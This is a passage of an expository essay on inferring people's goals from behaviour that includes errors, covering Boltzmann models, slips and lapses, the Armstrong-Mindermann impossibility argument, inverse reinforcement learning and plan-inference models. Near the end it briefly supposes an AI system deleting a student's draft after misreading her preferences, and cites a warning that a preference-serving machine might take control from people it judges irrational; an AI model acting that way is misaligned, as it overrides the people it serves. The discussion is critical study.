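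An agent's failure can be evidence for the goal it failed to reach, even if the observer believes bad planning is rare. If only 1 per cent of agents plan too few steps ahead, the probability that the goal is red still rises to 61 per cent, because bad planning would produce this particular action under the red goal but not under the other.

A Boltzmann observer concludes the opposite, that the agent must want the yellow gem. If the agent wanted the red gem, using the key on the wrong door would make the number of steps to the goal infinite, so the action would have a probability of zero. If it wanted the yellow gem, the same action would waste only a step or two. Alanqary and colleagues found a similar shift when they ran a Boltzmann model on a trial of this kind. As the agent unlocked the door, the probability of the red gem fell and most of the lost probability moved to the yellow gem,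 the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

Less serious planning mistakes can mislead a Boltzmann observer too. In one of the mazes that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used, the agent fetched a key, then had to go back for another key to open a second door. Their Boltzmann baseline continued to favour the yellow gem after the agent turned back. Under Boltzmann noise, an agent is fairly likely to undo its moves at random, so the return was consistent with wandering on the way to the yellow gem. An observer who expects agents to plan in short stretches can treat the return as the start of a new plan, and consider which gem requires the second key.

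### A near miss

Alanqary and colleagues give another example of goal confusion, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom. It intends to spell "pear" but builds "paer".

Turning "paer" into "pear" takes twelve actions, counting picking up a block and placing it separately, because the agent has to take off the top three blocks and put them back in a different order. Turning it into "reap" takes only eight, because "reap" is "paer" backwards and the agent can move each block directly onto the new tower. A Boltzmann observer therefore prefers "reap". If all the blocks began on the table, both words were initially six actions away, so the agent wastes four more actions if its goal is "pear" than if it is "reap". With β at 1, this favours "reap" by a factor of e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

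An observer who allows for misspellings has to consider how people who want each word tend to misspell it. Assuming only that the letters might end up in any order is not enough. Four different letters have 24 possible orders, so each word can be misspelled in 23 ways. If all 23 are equally likely, "paer" has a 1 in 23 chance among misspellings of "pear" and the same chance among misspellings of "reap", so two words that were equally probable before would remain at 50 per cent each.

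The observer also needs the assumption that small confusions are more common than large ones. Suppose that half of all misspellings swap two neighbouring letters and the rest are random. There are three neighbouring pairs in "pear", and swapping the middle one gives "paer". No such swap turns "reap" into "paer":

$$P(\text{paer}\mid\text{pear, misspelled})=\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{23}\approx0.188$$

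$$P(\text{paer}\mid\text{reap, misspelled})=\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{23}\approx0.022$$

If people misspell both words equally often, the probability that the writer meant "pear" is now about 90 per cent. The misspelling is evidence for the intended word because it resembles that word in the way misspellings usually do.

The same reasoning helps with some slips. Norman describes someone who tossed a dirty T-shirt into the toilet when the laundry basket was in another room. He explains that the person's intention specified the target too loosely, so another open container of about the same shape also matched. The person was probably trying to put the shirt in the basket, even though throwing it in the toilet made the laundry more work. Hardly anyone wants a T-shirt in the toilet, and someone who meant to use the basket could plausibly make this mistake.

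### Knowing the goal but not the error

So far, each example has allowed one kind of error in addition to ordinary slips. A real observer would have to consider several at once. The joint posterior gives a probability to every combination of a goal *g* and an error *e*:

$$P(g,e\mid\text{actions})\propto P(g)\,P(e\mid g)\,P(\text{actions}\mid g,e)$$

Summing the joint probabilities of goals and errors over the errors gives the probability of each goal, and summing them over the goals gives the probability of each error. An observer can be far more certain of the goal than of the error, or the reverse.

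Suppose the driver takes three streets towards home, makes a U-turn and drives one step back towards the store. As before, 5 per cent of drivers who want fish forget it. Another 3 per cent wrongly believe the road home runs past the store, and they also have a 20 per cent chance per step of discovering the problem. The table leaves out the factor of 0.95³ for the first three streets, which all three explanations share.

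| Explanation | Prior × probability of what happened | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Wants fish, forgot and then remembered | 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.00404 | 62% |
| Wants fish, had the wrong route in mind | 0.7 × 0.03 × 0.8² × 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.00243 | 37% |
| Wants to go home, slipped twice at the end | 0.3 × (1/60)² = 0.00008 | 1% |

The driver could also have wanted fish and slipped at three successive junctions, but the probability of that is less than 0.1 per cent. The neighbour can be about 99 per cent sure that the driver wants fish and still have little idea whether he forgot it or planned the wrong route. The 62 and 37 per cent are in the same ratio as the 5 and 3 per cent that the neighbour assumed at the start, because nothing in the drive has helped to tell the two errors apart.

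Alexander analysed 245 incidents reported by flight crews, and 88 of them were deviations from the intended altitude. She attributed 17 of these to slips, 42 to lapses and 29 to mistakes. One captain meant to set 8,000 feet but entered 3,000. Another intended to level off at 10,000 feet but was distracted by the first officer during the climb and failed to do so. In both cases, a controller watching the radar would know which altitude the crew was supposed to reach, but could not tell from the aircraft's height alone what had gone wrong in the cockpit.

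### Pauses, persistence and corrections

The time an agent takes to act can also be evidence. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) divide the likelihood into two parts, one for the actions and one for the time the agent spends thinking before them. They tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a maze. Participants first solved puzzles themselves, and planned for an average of 2.8 seconds when the goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. They then watched another player and judged which of two goals that player had.

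Before seeing any moves, people gave the easy goal an average probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 after a quick move, but only to 0.75 when a long pause preceded the same move, presumably because an easy goal shouldn't require so much thought. The effect of timing was modest compared with that of an informative move. Confidence in a goal rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when the player's move pointed towards it, and fell to 0.24 when the move pointed away from it. The model that best matched people's answers overall ignored timing.

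Pauses might help an observer tell kinds of error apart. In a capture error, a habit takes over without deliberation, so a driver who stops at a junction, studies the signs and then takes the road home has probably not made one. He may have a mistaken plan, or he may want to go home. This is a conjecture, since Zhang and colleagues compared goals, not kinds of error.

Persistence is more informative in the worked examples. Relative to an intention to go home, each further step along the wrong route makes repeated slips 57 times less credible but a lapse only 1.25 times less credible. After two or three steps, an observer who still believes in the original goal should have largely ruled out slips.

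The timing of a correction also helps to distinguish a slip from a lapse. A driver who slipped still has the intention and turns round at the next opportunity with probability 0.95. One who forgot has to remember first, which reduces the probability to 0.19. An immediate U-turn therefore favours a slip over a lapse by five to one, before the observer considers how common each error is.

There are psychological reasons to expect such a difference. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) explain in their review, *Prospective issues for error detection*, that a slip conflicts with the person's intention, so the person can notice it from the action itself. A mistake agrees with the person's plan, so the person can notice it only from the outcome. The driver with the wrong route in mind has no reason to turn round until he sees houses where he expected a fish store. A forgetful driver may remember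 at any point, perhaps when he passes a restaurant. If the neighbour knew the road well enough to see where the driver turned, the gap between the 62 and 37 per cent in the table could widen.

An observer may miss the fastest corrections. Blavier and colleagues describe experiments in which people had to choose quickly between two responses. Sometimes the muscle for the wrong response contracted, too weakly to produce a visible movement, before the person gave the right answer. These suppressed errors were ten times as common as actual ones. Other corrections can come long after the observer has stopped watching. Reason notes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that people often discover an omission only when they get home and find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table.

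How an observer gathers evidence can also hide differences between kinds of error. In Alexander's incidents, pilots detected 14 per cent of their own slips, 26 per cent of their lapses and 19 per cent of their mistakes. These differences were not statistically significant, and they don't show that people notice their slips most easily. But the reports probably leave out most of the slips that pilots quickly corrected.

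When an error would be difficult or pointless to correct, a person's failure to correct it is weak evidence that they intended the action. One of Norman's informants went to buy cigarettes from a vending machine and put twenty cents into the coffee machine by mistake. The informant noticed the error, but the machine would not return the money, so the informant took the coffee without really wanting it. A bystander would have seen a person pay for a coffee, wait for it and carry it away. Evidence of a different goal came only later, when the informant fetched more change, came back and bought cigarettes.

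## When behaviour cannot separate a wrong action from a wrong goal

The neighbour in the driving example had only two possible goals to consider and knew how often drivers slip or forget. An observer without that knowledge may be unable to infer a person's goal even after seeing everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and let him take the money on the table, but she calls, which means they compare hands.

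Perhaps Alice wants the money. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win big. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the two cases in which she means to call, and slips add two more. If Bob turns out to have the weaker hand, the same call fits all four:

| What Alice wants | What she expects | Her error |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | She has the better hand, judging by the odds | None |
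| To win money | Bob has the better hand, judging by his confidence | Slip: she meant to fold |
| To let Bob win big | Bob has the better hand, judging by his confidence | Planning mistake: she meant to call, but on a false belief |
| To let Bob win big | She has the better hand, judging by the odds | Slip: she meant to fold |

The obvious remedy is to watch Alice play other hands, especially ones in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would usually work with a human player, but they say it would work only because observers already assume a lot about people.

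### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function *R* says how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, and it contains all the person's skills, biases and errors. Together they produce the behaviour:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

The observer has to infer *p* and *R* from π. To make this as easy as they can, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Such an observer can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching for longer.

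The task is still impossible, because any reward function can be paired with some planner that yields π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns π. A man who drives home every evening might want fish every evening but have a planner that sends him home regardless. In the earlier formula for lapses, he would be a driver who always forgets, and the neighbour's 70 per cent confidence that he wants fish would never change.

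If an agent always chose the best action for its goal, an observer could remove much of the ambiguity by watching it in many different environments. Adding environments doesn't help here, because an unrestricted planner can also account for whatever the agent does in them.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that people usually rely on in cases of this sort, does not rule out absurd explanations, such as a planner that ignores its own goal, even though they look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner *p* and the goal *R*.

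The argument starts with a lower bound on the length of any explanation. Applying *p* to *R* gives the behaviour π, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself.

Several absurd explanations come very close to that floor. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner outputs π. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward, so she never makes an error. A third reverses the signs of both the reward and the planner, so she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option. Each needs only a description of π and a few more lines of code.

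A sensible explanation probably also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, and that strength can vary in odd ways. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so an explanation that matches one person's judgement has to include details that π does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step but do not prove it.

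Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity can't tell an observer whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. Take the correct planner and reward function, and put a minus sign in front of each. If −*p* is defined as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, the two signs cancel:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A person who wants money and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like one who wants to lose money and is fairly bad at losing it. The second explanation is only slightly longer than the first.

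The argument assumes that the planner can be any function and that the observer relies only on behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could rig a language so that the correct answer has the shortest description. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not change the result.

People may still be able to know what others want. They judge one another's goals and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and say that nobody could learn them from observation alone. In practice, anyone inferring a goal has to decide which of these assumptions to adopt.

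### Assuming a bias, learning a belief, learning a planner

One answer is to model how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this before the impossibility proof. Its agents can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of an outcome *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 now, so the agent prefers \$100 today. If both payments are 30 days further off, the \$100 is worth 100/31, or \$3.23, and the \$110 is worth 110/32, or \$3.44. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, then switches to the smaller one when it becomes available.

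In the main example, someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. An identical shop was nearer the starting point, so this was a poor route for someone who wanted doughnuts all along. The model infers that the person either chooses very erratically or failed to foresee the temptation. If they failed to foresee it, they must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

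Evans and colleagues then gave the model data on three outings. The person ate doughnuts on two of them, and on the third took a long detour to the cafe that avoided the tempting doughnut shop. The model inferred a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the cafe. A version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent chose the cafe, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Agreement with human judges is the only test available, because nobody knows what an imaginary diner really wants. The model depends on a fixed list of biases and on a decision to count what someone wants from a distance as the real preference and what they want at the shop door as the error.

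*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who have false beliefs about what their actions do. Their errors are planning mistakes, because the actions would have worked if those beliefs were true. The method first uses people's actions on tasks with known goals to estimate the beliefs that would make those actions nearly optimal. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the same people want when the goal is unknown.

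In one simulation, a user steered a point towards a target with keys that controlled acceleration. The user acted as if the keys controlled velocity and there were no inertia, and so kept overshooting. The method recovered exactly these beliefs. It needed several tasks because, with a single known target, the belief that every key leads straight there would explain any key press. When Reddy and colleagues tried a method that estimated the goals and the beliefs together, it did better than chance but much worse than their own method.

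They also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and their actions would have suited a slower version of the game better. The researchers then built an assistant that inferred where a player was trying to go by assuming the player had the slower physics in mind, and chose the action that would get the spacecraft there under the real physics. Players landed significantly more often with its help. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

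This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs it attributed to them. A player who understood the physics but reacted too late might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Their method requires known goals on the training tasks, beliefs that stay the same from task to task, and actions that are nearly optimal given those beliefs.

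In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate the whole planner so that they wouldn't have to choose a bias in advance. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks and some looked only a few steps ahead.

Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They recognised that this was not enough, because consistently maximising a reward produces the same behaviour as consistently minimising its opposite. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards, as in the lander study. In the other, it had no known rewards but was pushed towards near-optimal planners, which excludes an agent that always picks the worst option.

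Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt the estimates far more than learning helped them, even when some rewards were known. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

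### Mistakes that bets reveal

Economists have a similar problem because they traditionally infer people's preferences from their choices, which works only if people choose correctly. Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose using choices to identify people's mistakes first and then their preferences.

Their method begins with bets, which reveal beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that the next toss of a fair coin will be tails with probability *b*. An experimenter draws a number *r* between 0 and 1 and offers two bets. One pays a dollar with probability 1 − *r* if the coin lands tails, and the other pays a dollar with probability *r* if it lands heads. The first is the better bet when

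$$b(1-r)>(1-b)\,r, \quad\text{that is, when } b>r$$

The value of *r* at which the person switches bets is therefore the probability they give to tails.

The next step is to compare this belief with the truth. Köszegi and Rabin imagine someone who switches at 0.5 before seeing any tosses, at 0.55 after six heads in a row and at 0.45 after six tails. It is far more plausible that she believes a side that has not come up for a while is due, which is the gambler's fallacy, than that she has an odd taste for betting on that side.

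An observer who knows about the mistake can infer her preferences from her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. Each time, she has attached blueberries to the outcome she thinks more likely, so she must like them better. An observer who attributed her bets to a liking for certain coin tosses could not tell which berries she prefers.

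The same approach works for beliefs about oneself. A hungry person might bet that she will order a full meal later, but no longer be hungry when the time comes and order only a starter. If she loses such bets whenever her appetite changes, she is misjudging what she will want.

All this assumes that people value money equally whichever way a coin lands or whatever they order. Köszegi and Rabin reply to critics that the standard approach also needs assumptions that no choice can confirm. For example, the fact that someone always chooses cake over a painful death doesn't rule out that she would be delighted by a painful death if she had no choice about it.

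Their bets detect false beliefs, a source of planning mistakes. Dembo's procedure measures errors closer to slips, random errors in carrying out choices, by examining one person's choices from many menus. It assumes that the intended choices are rational, so it would not account for a consistent bias.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A model's fit to behaviour is weak evidence that it has found the right goal. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that behaviour provides in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of methods from economics and machine learning. With ten situations and four actions, their formulas give 30 independent choice probabilities to observe and 431 quantities to infer, counting the agent's rewards, its beliefs about what each action leads to and how much it values the future.

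They also describe a trivial way to fit any behaviour perfectly, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a driver turns towards home nine times out of ten, and the reward for each turn is set to the natural log of its frequency. The reward is then −0.11 for the turn towards home and −2.30 for the turn to the fish store, and a choice rule closely related to the Boltzmann model reproduces the nine-to-one split exactly. If some of the turns towards home were capture errors, these rewards still represent them as things the driver wanted.

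*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states that a model of this family can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If the agent doesn't choose actions the way the model assumes, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. The problem is less severe when the observer has a short list of possible goals, as the neighbour did, because some behaviour will then fit every goal on the list badly.

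An observer who has inferred the wrong reward function may not notice until circumstances change. As Rawat and Rust explain, two reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in a new environment. Experiments can therefore help. If the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices, watching the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer doesn't know how the agent makes choices. Suppose roadworks close the driver's usual road home and he goes to the fish store. This suggests that habit had been leading him astray only if the observer assumes that a habit is tied to a particular road.

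Sometimes it is safer to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred what professional tennis players believed about their chances with different serves. The researchers could reasonably assume that every server wanted to win. When the goal is unknown, beliefs are hard to infer too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far behaviour leaves an agent's model of the world undetermined, and what range of actions the agent might therefore take in new conditions.

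Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built a richer error model in which the number of steps a person looks ahead varies with the situation. They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. It correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in the first task and 72 per cent in the second, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard model that assumes unlimited foresight.

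To separate foresight from reward, Kim and colleagues assumed that the same reward function applies however far ahead a person looks. Their results make a good case that limited foresight describes how people act in these tasks. They do not show that the inferred rewards are closer to what the participants wanted, because nobody measured that independently.

Another common assumption is that a person's way of acting stays fixed while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human error relies on this assumption, and instead studies people who are still learning. A beginner's early failures may be poor evidence of the mistakes they will make a week later.

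### What a wrong error model costs

An observer who allows for too few errors will mistake errors for preferences. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value. More data doesn't help, because the error is systematic. Random slips tend to average out over many occasions, but a strong habit or temptation looks more like a preference each time the person acts on it.

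Allowing for the wrong kind of error can be just as bad as allowing for none. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes too late. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helpful AI system might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

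The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real preference as an error. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the visit to the doughnut shop, some thought that the person might simply like the second shop better. If so, an observer who blames temptation has misread what the person wanted. Other apparent errors may be sensible ways to save effort. A shopper who buys the more expensive of two identical products may have decided that comparing prices was not worth the time. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) provides a test for whether a pattern of apparent mistakes is consistent with people weighing the benefits of information against the attention needed to acquire it.

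Dismissing preferences becomes more dangerous when the observer can intervene. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine designed to serve a person's preferences would have reason to take control from that person if it judged them irrational. If its model of the person's errors were wrong, it would take control to pursue something the person never wanted.

But an observer who ignores errors they understand can also lose information about the person's goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would keep away from a hole whatever they wanted, so an observer couldn't infer their goal from their path. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for whichever reward they value more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference from the mistake.

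One way to check an error model is to ask people which of their choices they regard as errors. Nielsen and Rehbeck (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022) gave people an incentive to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and when a choice broke one of their own rules, they had a chance to reconsider. Many changed the choice to fit the rule. These revisions, like the spoken thoughts of people playing puzzle games, provide evidence that the original actions could not. However, an observer still has to assume that the revised choice is closer to what the person wants.

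## Models that give each error its own cause

An observer needs assumptions about how people go wrong, and a model must state them precisely enough to compute with. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) does this for one kind of error, a plan that rests on a false belief.

### A plan that cannot work

Pollack studied the questions people ask a computer help system. Earlier help systems used a single store of facts about what each action achieves to represent both the system's knowledge and the user's beliefs. That causes trouble when the user is wrong about what an action achieves, because nothing in the store connects the action to the user's goal.

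Pollack treated a plan as a state of mind. Someone has a plan if they believe they can carry out certain actions, believe those actions will achieve the goal, and intend to carry them out for that purpose. If one of these beliefs is false, the plan is invalid, but it is still a plan with a goal. A person who phones a hospital to ask how Kathy is feeling has a plan to find out, even if Kathy has already gone home.

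In her main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty can read it. The help system has information that this setting keeps out everyone except faculty and the system manager, who can override permissions. Tom is the system manager, so the plan will fail.

The system then looks for a belief that would explain why the user expects the plan to work. The user may know both conditions but not Tom's job, in which case the helpful reply is that Tom is the system manager. Or the user may have the same goal and know Tom's job but not the second condition, in which case the helpful reply is that permissions don't apply to the system manager.

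Pollack limited the false beliefs that the system could attribute to a user. In the second case, the user's rule is the system's own rule with one condition missing. Suppose instead that both sides know Tom is on the faculty. A faculty-only setting would let him in, and the system can find no similar belief to explain the request. Pollack calls such a question incoherent, and compares it to asking how to stand on one's head in order to talk to Kathy. This limit serves the same purpose as the assumption that misspellings resemble the intended word. Without such a limit, an observer could explain any action as a step towards any goal by inventing a strange enough belief.

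The user in this example states the goal. When a question mentions only an action, the same rules let the system infer a goal that the action might serve. Pollack built a small program, SPIRIT, that handled a few such questions about email. It used logical rules without probabilities, so it couldn't measure how much more likely one false belief was than another. It also couldn't represent slips. If a user meant to type "staff" and typed "faculty", the program would search for a false belief that the user didn't have.

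### Goal, plan and action as separate steps

Alanqary and colleagues put a probability on each step between wanting something and doing it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
g_0 &\sim P(g_0) && \text{original goal}\\
g_t &\sim P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, g_0) && \text{current goal}\\
p_t &\sim P(p_t \mid s_t, p_{t-1}, g_t) && \text{plan}\\
a_t &\sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t) && \text{action}\\
s_{t+1} &\sim P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) && \text{next state}
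\end{aligned}
$$

Here ~ means "is drawn from", and *t* counts the steps. The observer sees only the states, with a little noise, and tries to infer the original goal $g_0$.

The second line produces goal confusion. At each step, with probability $\varepsilon_g$, the model replaces the agent's correct goal with a garbled version, or restores the correct goal if it is already garbled. In the block-stacking task, the garbled version is a random reordering of the word's letters. An $\varepsilon_g$ of 0.2 best matched people's judgements, so a confusion lasts five steps on average.

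Because the same probability governs switching to the wrong word and switching back, an agent in a long task would have the wrong word in mind about half the time, which is far too often to describe people spelling "pear". The effect is weaker in practice because the agent consults its goal only when it makes a new plan, so a goal that changes and changes back between plans doesn't affect what it does.

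The agent makes a new plan when the old one runs out, or when it finds itself in a state that the plan didn't anticipate. It then searches ahead, examining one possible state after another until it reaches the goal or exhausts its budget η, the number of states it is willing to examine. Alanqary and colleagues took this part of the model from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who drew the budget at random from a negative binomial distribution:

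$$P(\eta=k)=\binom{k+r-1}{k}\,q^{k}(1-q)^{r}$$

One can picture a planner who, after each state, feels like giving up with probability 1 − *q*, and who stops the *r*th time this happens. With the fitted values, *r* = 2 and *q* = 0.9, the average budget is 18 states. About 11 per cent of searches get four states or fewer, and about 3 per cent get 50 or more.

The search is also noisy. For each state, the planner adds the cost of getting there, *c*, to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, *h*. An ordinary search of this type, known as A*, always examines the state with the lowest total next. In this model, the planner picks a state with a probability that falls as the total rises:

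$$P(\text{examine } s)\propto \exp\!\big(-[\,c(s)+h(s,g)\,]/\gamma\big)$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the noise affects which possibilities the agent considers, and the agent can then carry out the resulting plan without error.

In the maze with the coloured gems, the estimate *h* ignores locked doors. A step along the direct route to the red gem adds one to the number of steps taken and takes one off the estimated distance left, so the total stays the same. A step towards the side room with the spare keys adds one to both, so the total rises by two. With γ at its fitted value of 0.5, the planner is about 2 per cent as likely to examine that step as one on the direct route, so it explores the direct route first. With a large budget, it discovers that the second door is a dead end and turns to the side room. If the budget runs out before then, the agent sets off on the partial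 plan and wastes its only key.

The last source of error is execution. With probability $\varepsilon_a$, the agent slips and takes one of the other available actions at random, as in the driving example. A slip usually puts the agent in a state that its plan doesn't cover, so it plans again from there and often corrects the error at once.

A single move can have any of these causes. Suppose an agent that wants to spell "pear" from top to bottom puts the E directly on the R, where the A should go. It may have picked up the wrong block, had "paer" in mind, or not looked far enough ahead to see that the E would be in the way. If the agent immediately takes the E off, a slip becomes more likely. If it adds the A and then the P, goal confusion would explain all three moves with one error.

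Computing the exact posterior would require summing over every possible sequence of goals, plans and actions, so the observer works with a sample of guesses, 300 for the maze and 500 for the blocks. Each guess starts as a goal drawn from the prior. Whenever the agent moves, the observer runs the model forward one step for every guess, extending the guess's plan if necessary, and gives more weight to guesses whose predicted state matches the observed one. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the observer copies those and drops the ones with little weight. It can also give some guesses a new goal that the agent now seems close to, or a new plan that starts where the old guess diverged from the agent's behaviour. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that share it.

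### What the model leaves out

The execution step covers only random slips, so the model cannot represent capture errors. This is a large omission for everyday behaviour, but it matters less for a maze or a set of blocks, because people have no habits involving them.

Planning mistakes come from the short, noisy search. The agent can fail to look ahead, but it can't hold a false belief about the environment, because Alanqary and colleagues assume that the agent and observer share the same model of it. Their method therefore doesn't cover the driver who wrongly thinks his usual road runs past the fish store, the kind of person Pollack had in mind.

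The model has no term for lapses. The closest is temporary goal confusion, in which the agent leaves its original goal, acts competently on another and later returns. The garbling step could be changed to replace "buy fish" with "go home", but forgetting and remembering would still share one probability, which is wrong for lapses. A driver with a 5 per cent chance of forgetting the fish at each junction would, after forgetting, have only a 5 per cent chance of remembering it at each later one, and would take 20 junctions on average to remember.

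Skipped steps are even harder to model. Someone who forgets a letter on the hall table still wants to post it and carries out the rest of the plan. But in the model, an agent that fails to take a planned action must take a different one. It then replans from wherever it ends up, and the new plan will usually include the missing step.

To represent lapses, the model would need to track whether the agent still remembers the errand in the driving example, and make the agent replan whenever that changed. It would also need to give each planned step some chance of being dropped without the agent noticing. Roy's kitchen software allows for forgotten steps, but it models only their effect on the sequence of actions, not what the person remembers.

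The observer in the block-stacking task also knows in advance that the goal is one of five words. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) allows any English word that the letters can spell. In its model, the agent plans directly from a single goal, with no step that garbles the goal first. Adding such a step would be difficult, because with a whole dictionary of candidates, a misspelling of one word is more likely to resemble, or even be, another.

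### Learning how far someone plans

In the model of Alanqary and colleagues, every agent draws its budget from the same distribution. An observer who has watched someone for a while might know better. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer what people want together with how much computation each person, or group of people, tends to use:

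$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_{b}P(b\mid i)\;P(a\mid s,R,b)$$

Here *b* is the budget, *i* is the person or group and *R* is the reward function, which describes what they want. The sum requires an answer for every possible budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid a separate run for each one by using algorithms that can stop at any point and return their best answer so far. For example, a search that looks 20 moves ahead produces the answers for shorter searches along the way.

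They illustrate the idea with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when finding the route takes a harder search, even though the best route to the orange star is no longer than before. A Boltzmann model can't account for the switch because it assigns each action a probability based on its true value, which hasn't changed.

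Jacob and colleagues tested the approach on simulated routes through mazes, on people's descriptions of colours and on human chess games. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions.

| Task | Prediction | Inferred budget | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Agent's next move | 44 | 20 |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7 | 83.5 |
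| Chess, grouped by player's rating | Player's next move | 44.17 | 43.77 |
| Chess, grouped by opponent's rating | Player's next move | 44.17 | 43.84 |
| Chess, grouped by time limit | Player's next move | 44.15 | 43.61 |

The method's large advantage in the mazes comes from an easy test, because Jacob and colleagues generated the routes with their own model, using agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method recovered those budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's noise setting barely differed between the shallowest and the deepest planners. The researchers attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, so even with the right error model, it was harder to recover what the agents wanted than how far ahead they planned.

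In the colour game, a speaker had to describe one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. A speaker might call a purple patch "blue" because another patch was also purple. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener will interpret the words. Inferring the budget made almost no difference when the researchers grouped players by skill. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the result was slightly worse than the Boltzmann model's, and also worse than the 83.3 per cent scored by a model that took every description literally.

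The chess results are consistently better, but by about half a percentage point or less. The comparison model was a tree search rather than a Boltzmann model, with an adjustable setting for how strongly it favours the moves people typically play. The chess experiments also did not test goal inference, because the researchers assumed every player wanted to win.

The inferred budgets are more informative than these scores suggest. They rose with a chess player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to speak literally, and stronger ones did so only some of the time. In the earlier example of the wasted key, an observer who had seen the agent play before could replace the assumed 30 per cent share of short-sighted planners with an estimate for that agent.

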